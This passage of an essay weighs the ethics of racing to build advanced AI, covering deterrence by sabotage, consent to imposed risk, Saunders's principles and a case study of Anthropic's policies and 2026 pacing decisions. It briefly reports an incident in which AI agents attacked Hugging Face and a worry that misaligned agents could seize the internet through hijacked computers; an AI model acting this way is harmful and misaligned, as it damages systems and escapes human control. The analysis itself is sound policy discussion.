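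Critch would prefer many institutions to bring about the change together, which Critch calls a pivotal process. One simplified example is an "AI immune system" that makes the internet much more secure and can physically shut down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Imposing it on the world would be a pivotal act if one company did it alone, but the same system would come from a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. Critch thinks a pivotal process would be safer because the change could come piece by piece, but does not predict that people will manage to coordinate it.

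Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds gentler only because it is vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. Another commenter asked what would happen when the system wrongly identified a rogue AI, or found one in a country that had not agreed to take part.

These questions show that involving more institutions does not eliminate coercion, but it still matters who authorizes the coercion and who can stop it. States that build a system in stages can notice mistakes and withdraw, whereas nobody may be able to correct a company that has already used its AI to overpower everyone else. Critch therefore makes a stronger case against a company acting alone than for any particular shared plan.

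### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose preventing a race by threatening sabotage, instead of trying to win it. They call their plan mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, any state that tried to build superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project, first by covert sabotage or open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by physical attack, so none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such threats would be cheaper than racing and less likely to fail.

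The main objection is that the threats could lead to war. AI projects may become much harder to infiltrate or hack, partly because they can use AI to find and repair their own weaknesses. Missiles would then be the only credible threat. A state might also wrongly believe that a rival was secretly training a very advanced system in a particular data centre, and attack it. The plan works only if everyone involved knows about the threat and believes it, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall the lesson from nuclear history that someone always misses the message.

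Deterrence would probably not last, either, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let people build very capable AI without huge data centres that a rival can find and attack. Meanwhile, states may train AI systems to prevail over rival states, which could make those systems more likely to seek power. But deterrence could provide time for safety research, and a race also raises the risk of nuclear war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which risk is greater, and think deterrence deserves further study.

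Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that many policymakers still regard as science fiction. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself at great speed, and note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. If their doubts are right, preventive war is less likely, but the proposal is also weaker, because a threat does not deter if nobody expects the state to carry it out. The most dangerous case is one in which a state ignores the threat because it wrongly thinks its rival is bluffing.

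Even if deterrence is defensible, it is a policy for states. A company that sabotaged its competitors would be trying to win while still building the technology itself. Saunders mentions sabotage as a possible alternative to racing, citing Allied operations against heavy-water production in occupied Norway and the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme. But Saunders would not condone it today, and would only ever consider it if a government carried it out against a party that was behaving recklessly.

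### Whether racing needs consent

A developer could reject all four extreme means and still wrong people by racing. Häggström imagines an impatient taxi driver who reaches an opening bridge and asks the passengers whether to try jumping it. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver is reckless but does ask, while Sam Altman, Häggström observes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives OpenAI may be risking.

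A developer can reply that it needs no permission to race if racing makes people safer, and in the two-outcome example racing lowers the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. But racing also changes who would cause the catastrophe. It raises the chance that the developer's own AI will do so from zero to 4.8% (0.4 × 12%) and lowers the chance that a rival's AI will from 20% to 13.2%. Someone who cares only about results will look at the total, but someone who thinks it is worse to cause deaths than to fail to prevent them will ask what entitles the developer to impose the 4.8% risk. The developer's own estimate of its safety seems a poor answer, since that estimate may well be wrong.

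In medicine, the patient's informed consent would decide which means are permissible, but this standard is hard to apply to a project that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could stop almost any large project, including most of the technology that has made people richer. According to Häggström, Hansson thinks anything less than a veto should not count as informed consent, because individuals would have no right to opt out.

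In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hansson makes a similar point about driving. Every driver slightly raises the risk of death for others in the same town. If each resident could forbid everyone else to drive, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Hansson suggests instead that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, but that other considerations, such as a fair exchange of risks and benefits, can override it. I may expose you to the risk of my driving if you may expose me to the risk of yours. More generally, a risk is acceptable if it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

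Philosophers still disagree about what a right against imposed risk is. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, thinks they have focused on the nature of rights when they should examine the nature of risk. But Hansson's test is clear enough to apply to an AI race. Two racing companies expose each other to similar risks, but most people build no AI and expose the companies to no comparable risk. A fair exchange would therefore have to give the public a share of the benefits large enough to make the risk worth taking. A promise that AI will one day cure diseases does not yet give them that share, particularly if they could lose their jobs before the cures arrive and have no say in who gets them.

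Häggström also looks for something between a veto and no consent at all. He thinks the public as a whole would have to consent through elections in which AI risk was a central issue and voters were well informed about it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met. Even such an election would bind only one country, while the risk extends to every country, but it would still be far better than leaving the decision to a company's executives.

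### Saunders's principles

Saunders offers eight principles for people making such decisions. Two apply to any high-risk decision, meaning one where there are reasonable arguments that an option could lead to disaster or worse.

1. *Seek the broadest legitimate authority that circumstances allow.* This should ideally include the public and people in other countries. At the very least, some of those deciding should have no money or power at stake. Fear of leaking secrets is not a sufficient excuse without a specific threat, and a developer can ask in advance about hypothetical situations.
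2. *Do not impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.* Independent reviewers should check the evidence, and the benefits should far exceed the costs, perhaps by ten times.

Saunders thinks that even a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom would probably have been too high for the first nuclear test in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but Saunders accepts the test on the grounds that calculations had ruled this out beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström is less sure that they had. He quotes a 1946 report that found such a disaster very unlikely but still called further work "highly desirable". If people can disagree about whether the evidence was overwhelming in nuclear physics, they will find it much harder to agree about AI.

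Requiring the benefit to be ten times the harm would rule out racing in the two-outcome example. Racing gives the developer a 40% chance of replacing a rival that is 10 percentage points more dangerous, which reduces expected risk by 4 points, but acceleration adds 2 points. The benefit is only twice the harm. To meet the requirement, the developer would have to be 50 points safer than the rival, which is impossible when the rival's entire risk is 20%, or its entry would have to add no more than 0.4 points of risk.

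The other principles concern racing. By Saunders's definition, someone is racing if they do something that would otherwise be bad for other people, on the grounds that it helps them win and that their winning is better for the world. A developer can therefore be racing even if it does not make anyone else hurry.

3. *Have an exit strategy.* Write down the conditions for stopping, such as a comfortable lead. A company need not close, because it can work on making existing models more reliable.
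4. *Keep accurate information about the race.* Don't race against your own shadow.
5. *Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the risks of racing.*
6. *Seriously try the alternatives.* Negotiation is cheap compared with racing, and a country can also attract its rival's best scientists.
7. *Do not give power to people who cannot be held to account.* The physicist Leo Szilard helped persuade the American government to take the atomic bomb seriously, but his later petition about its use never reached President Truman.
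8. *Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.*

Saunders began thinking about these principles while OpenAI was drafting rules for dangerous models. The first draft left open whether the company would release a model it rated a critical risk, its highest category. When Saunders objected, a senior executive asked whether Saunders couldn't imagine a situation where one would want to release such a model. OpenAI then committed not to do so unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive could still overrule the safety advisers. Saunders eventually resigned, and thinks leaving is the safest default for employees who see bad decisions going uncorrected and cannot hold anyone responsible.

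## Checking a real decision: Anthropic from 2021 to 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and the company has had to choose between racing and holding back ever since. Its founders had already helped start the race. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), several of them showed in 2019 that AI models improve predictably as they get larger and train on more data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

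### Why Anthropic builds frontier AI

Anthropic gives three main reasons for building frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. Each belongs in a different place in the decision table.

One reason is that others will build AI anyway. Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". This claim concerns the row for holding back, where a rival wins, and it implies that this would be bad even if the rival's AI were safe. But it covers only authoritarian rivals. OpenAI and Google are American, so to justify competing with them Anthropic also needs a safety margin over them.

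Another reason is that safety research needs frontier models. Anthropic argued in 2023 that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If Anthropic publishes the results, the research can lower the chance of catastrophe whoever wins, which offsets some of the harm from speeding up the race. However, this is a reason to stay near the frontier, not to lead. Anthropic wanted to avoid a situation in which the most safety-conscious researchers worked only with systems far behind the frontier.

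This research does not always require a product. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Withholding Claude did not prevent a commercial race, and nobody knows whether it delayed one by a few months.

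The remaining reason is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company makes its competitors more careful. Amodei says that when people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

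The earlier formula for the break-even margin leaves this effect out, but it is easy to add. Let s be the share of the safety margin that rivals close by copying the developer. As before, m is the safety margin, a the acceleration cost and p the chance of winning. Racing is then safer than holding back alone if

m × [p + (1 − p)s] > a.

In the two-outcome example, the margin was 10 percentage points, acceleration added 2 points of risk, and the developer had a 40% chance of winning. If rivals close half the gap, again an illustrative figure, the break-even margin falls from 5 points to about 2.9, and the chance of catastrophe if the developer races falls from 18% to 15%. If rivals copied everything, who won would no longer affect safety.

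This makes the race to the top the most promising of the three reasons, but it also strengthens the case for following closely. In the earlier table, a follower had a 15% chance of winning and added only 0.5 points of risk. If a leader could get rivals to close half the gap, a follower that got them to close just 47% of it would do better. So the choice between leading and following may depend on how much less influence a follower has.

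### From a promise to pause to a comparison with rivals

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the original policy Anthropic would pause if the safeguards were not ready in time, regardless of what competitors were doing.

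Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July revision, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

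This argument compares racing with holding back alone. It is sound if the developer's safety margin is large enough, but otherwise wrong. Any company that believes it is responsible can use the same argument, even if it is mistaken, and if all of them do, none will pause.

The new policy includes promises to delay, but they depend on what competitors do. The promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

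| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay until it does |
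| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

In the table, Anthropic does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with competitors whose safety is poor or unknown. A pause would hurt Anthropic most in that situation, which is perhaps also the most likely one. In April 2026 the company clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to its judgement at the time.

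Anthropic's old policy limited the risk from its own models, much like the compromise of ruling out any option above a maximum risk. The new policy compares options, so Anthropic can accept a higher risk from its own models if it thinks the alternative is worse for the world. The change may be right, but outsiders will find it harder to tell when the company has broken its word.

#### OpenAI's opposite promise

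OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

An example with two companies shows why this could help. Suppose the leader's AI carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and the follower's 20%. If the follower races, it has a 30% chance of winning and adds 2 percentage points of risk whoever wins, so the overall risk is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 22% = 15%. If it stops, the risk is 10%. If both companies' AI carried a 10% risk, stopping would still lower the overall risk from 12% to 10%, so the promise can be worth keeping even when the leader is no safer than the follower.

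The charter was still on OpenAI's website in 2025, but it is unclear whether the company still considers itself bound by the clause. OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was both safe enough and close enough, and it has a strong commercial reason not to. It has kept competing with Anthropic, which many people would call safety-conscious. Anthropic's promise to slow down when clearly ahead has a similar weakness, since the company can always find some evidence that a rival is catching up.

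### The calls to slow down in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on arms control. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted to continue at full speed. Anthropic did not answer the magazine's questions about how the mechanism would work.

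A month later, employees of several AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter had 1,171 signatories in one version and 1,386 in a later copy, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. Nearly half of the early signatories worked at Anthropic.

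The letter asks for the means to slow down because each company and country is under intense pressure not to do so alone. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. In a comment on the letter, Leo Gao of OpenAI went further, writing that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that survival requires a coordinated slowdown. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, warned that the plan would work only if it was international and that doing it badly could make things worse.

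A developer filling in the decision table has reason to raise the estimated chance of a joint slowdown after this letter, because rivals' chief scientists are asking for a way to slow down. OpenAI had also just paused some of its own work. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to Sam Altman, the company was forced to pause model training after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But signing a letter is easy, and the employees who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

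Amodei made his own call to slow down in September. He gave two reasons:

- AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results.
- The Hugging Face incident showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers, perhaps causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

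Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that companies and governments in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that those governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He immediately committed Anthropic to admitting evaluators, but did not propose to stop training models.

Amodei's reasons support a joint slowdown more directly than they support a change in what Anthropic does alone. If AI is more dangerous than he had thought, but equally so whoever builds it, the break-even margin stays the same. However, he also thinks that extra time for alignment work is much more useful now than it was in 2023. If so, haste does more harm now, and the acceleration cost has risen. In the two-outcome example, an increase from 2 points to 4 would raise the break-even margin from 5 points to 10, and racing would be no safer than holding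 back. His argument for a joint slowdown therefore weakens the case for racing without one, unless Anthropic's safety margin or its influence on others has also grown.

### The six-week delay

Anthropic had announced some temporary changes of pace by early September. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier", not ad hoc decisions.

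In November the company went further. It decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment. The delay was a real sacrifice by industry standards. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead over another American company, and in the passage StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

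The delay to dangerous AI is probably much shorter than the weeks of lead over competitors that a company can give up. Lifland estimates a median delay of 2 to 3 days, because Anthropic's other research continues.

Amodei's other proposals would do more. He wants a law requiring companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests these proposals in the AI Futures Project's model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, whereas Amodei had hoped in September for an extra year or two. The delays were short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates all come from one model of how AI speeds up research,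 so they could be wrong in the same direction, but nobody has published a better estimate of what the delay achieved.

A delay may also matter because of how competitors respond. In February an Anthropic executive argued against unilateral commitments, but in November the company slowed down unilaterally. If competitors also slow down, the benefit could be far larger than 2 or 3 days. If they use the six weeks to catch up, the delay may only have made Anthropic less likely to win.

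### Which decision rule fits Amodei's words

Amodei thinks the size of the risk from AI depends on what developers and governments do. He therefore disagrees with people who picture AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" whose odds of disaster nobody can change.

Amodei is right that the probability of catastrophe isn't fixed, but every rule that uses probabilities can allow for that. The decision table already gives each option its own chance of catastrophe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risk very small, but he accepts that nobody can reduce it to zero. A developer therefore still needs a decision rule to judge whether the remaining risk is worth taking.

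Amodei has not stated a decision rule, and his words fit several. He writes that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without the company. In a table with only two outcomes, almost any rule except maximin recommends the option with the lower risk. The Responsible Scaling Policy requires Anthropic to consider whether a model's benefits to the world justify its risks. That sounds like expected utility, but it also fits rules that cap utility or give extra weight to worse outcomes.

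Other passages sound more like worst-case reasoning. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". If he thought their victory would be worse than extinction, maximin might require racing at almost any risk, but he does not compare the two. In 2023 Anthropic described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. It wrote that it should always act on the assumption that this scenario might be real unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. A strict worst-case rule would then have required it to stop. Anthropic instead concluded that it should look for evidence that the scenario was real and raise the alarm if it found any.

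Amodei gives more information about the facts than about the decision rule, but not enough to fill in the table.

| What the calculation needs | What Amodei has given | What he has not given |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | How that would change if Anthropic held back |
| Chance of winning | The typical gaps between companies, in months | A probability that Anthropic wins |
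| Acceleration cost | An admission that being ahead speeds up the field | By how much, and how much risk that adds |
| Safety margin | Examples of Anthropic's caution | A comparison with any particular rival |
| Value of a joint slowdown | A belief that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk | The chance of getting one |
| Utilities | Large benefits, and a strong wish to stop authoritarian states from winning | How bad their victory would be compared with extinction |

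The 25% estimate of overall risk attracts the most attention, but it is the one number that drops out of the break-even formula. The numbers the formula needs are missing. Nobody could give them precisely, but rough ranges would let outsiders check the reasoning. For example, if five companies are evenly matched, each has a 20% chance of winning. If Anthropic's racing adds 2 percentage points of risk by speeding up development and doesn't lead rivals to improve their safety, Anthropic would have to be at least 10 points safer than its rivals to justify racing.

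### The critics and Anthropic's answers

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but thinks it comes second to his commercial ambitions. Karpf writes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require competitors to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also doubts that outside evaluators can restrain a company without the force of law, and compares them to Arthur Andersen, the firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

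Amodei has since answered part of this. In November he proposed laws that would make evaluators mandatory and let the government block dangerous training. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, and wants states to remain free in most areas to pass stricter laws than the federal government. A company that wanted only to regulate itself probably wouldn't ask for these things. He adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. But these answers don't remove the conflict of interest, because a leader benefits from rules that slow everyone down equally, even if the rules are good.

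In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports several of the proposed laws but objects to the strategy behind them. Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top, and it encourages others to join both races. Mowshowitz doesn't think leading the second race justifies running the first, because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and a company can set an example from second place. In terms of the formula above, he questions whether rivals would become much safer by copying Anthropic. Amodei replies that AI can be built safely and that Anthropic's record supports its approach. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, with some good decisions that required sacrifices, some bad ones and some that circumstances forced on the company.

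Häggström makes the most radical criticism. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he imagines someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14-day wait he revised that to 85. If six more generations of models led to a loss of control, six 14-day waits would delay it by at most 84 days. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do.

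Anthropic answers in its policy that stopping alone could make the world less safe. That is a good answer if only the likelihood of a catastrophe matters and Anthropic really is much safer than its rivals. It is a poor answer to the objection that a company may not impose such a risk at all, just as a driver may not endanger passengers on the grounds that the next driver would be worse. Häggström also overstates his case a little, because a company that stops removes only the danger it creates itself. But Anthropic could stop and use its prominence to persuade others to do the same, which is what supporters of a unilateral halt have in mind.

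Häggström has also accused Amodei of motivated reasoning, driven more by glory and ambition than by money. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that people who do not build AI every day are "wildly miscalibrated" about how often neat arguments turn out to be wrong. Häggström replies that if experience in the laboratory gives Amodei reason to expect a good outcome, he should explain that reason. This is a fair request, because practical experience is worth something, but the people who have it also chose to race and may be biased.

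### What would count as evidence

The outcome will not show whether Anthropic decided well. In the two-outcome example, people avoid a catastrophe 82% of the time if the developer races and 80% of the time if it holds back, so a safe future would be almost no evidence of which choice was better. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to learn from the outcome.

Evidence about the separate claims would be more useful, and some is already available. If the race to the top works, competitors should adopt Anthropic's safety practices soon after it introduces them, including expensive or time-consuming ones, and should do so more often than they would have anyway. GovAI notes that voluntary frameworks like the Responsible Scaling Policy became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This is good evidence that such policies can spread. If competitors also copied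 Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, that would count against the theory.

If competitors bring forward releases or cut short safety tests after Anthropic launches a strong model, Anthropic's presence is accelerating the race. Internal records from several companies could reveal this, and investigators or courts might one day obtain them. The best evidence on the safety margin would be a comparison by evaluators with similar access to Anthropic and its rivals.

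The six-week delay will be easier to judge. Anthropic could publish the standard it was trying to meet and let its evaluators report whether it had done so by January. If Anthropic then started pretraining without having met the standard, the delay would look like a change of schedule. If it waited longer in order to meet it, even as a competitor caught up, that would be strong evidence that it is willing to give up some of its lead for safety.
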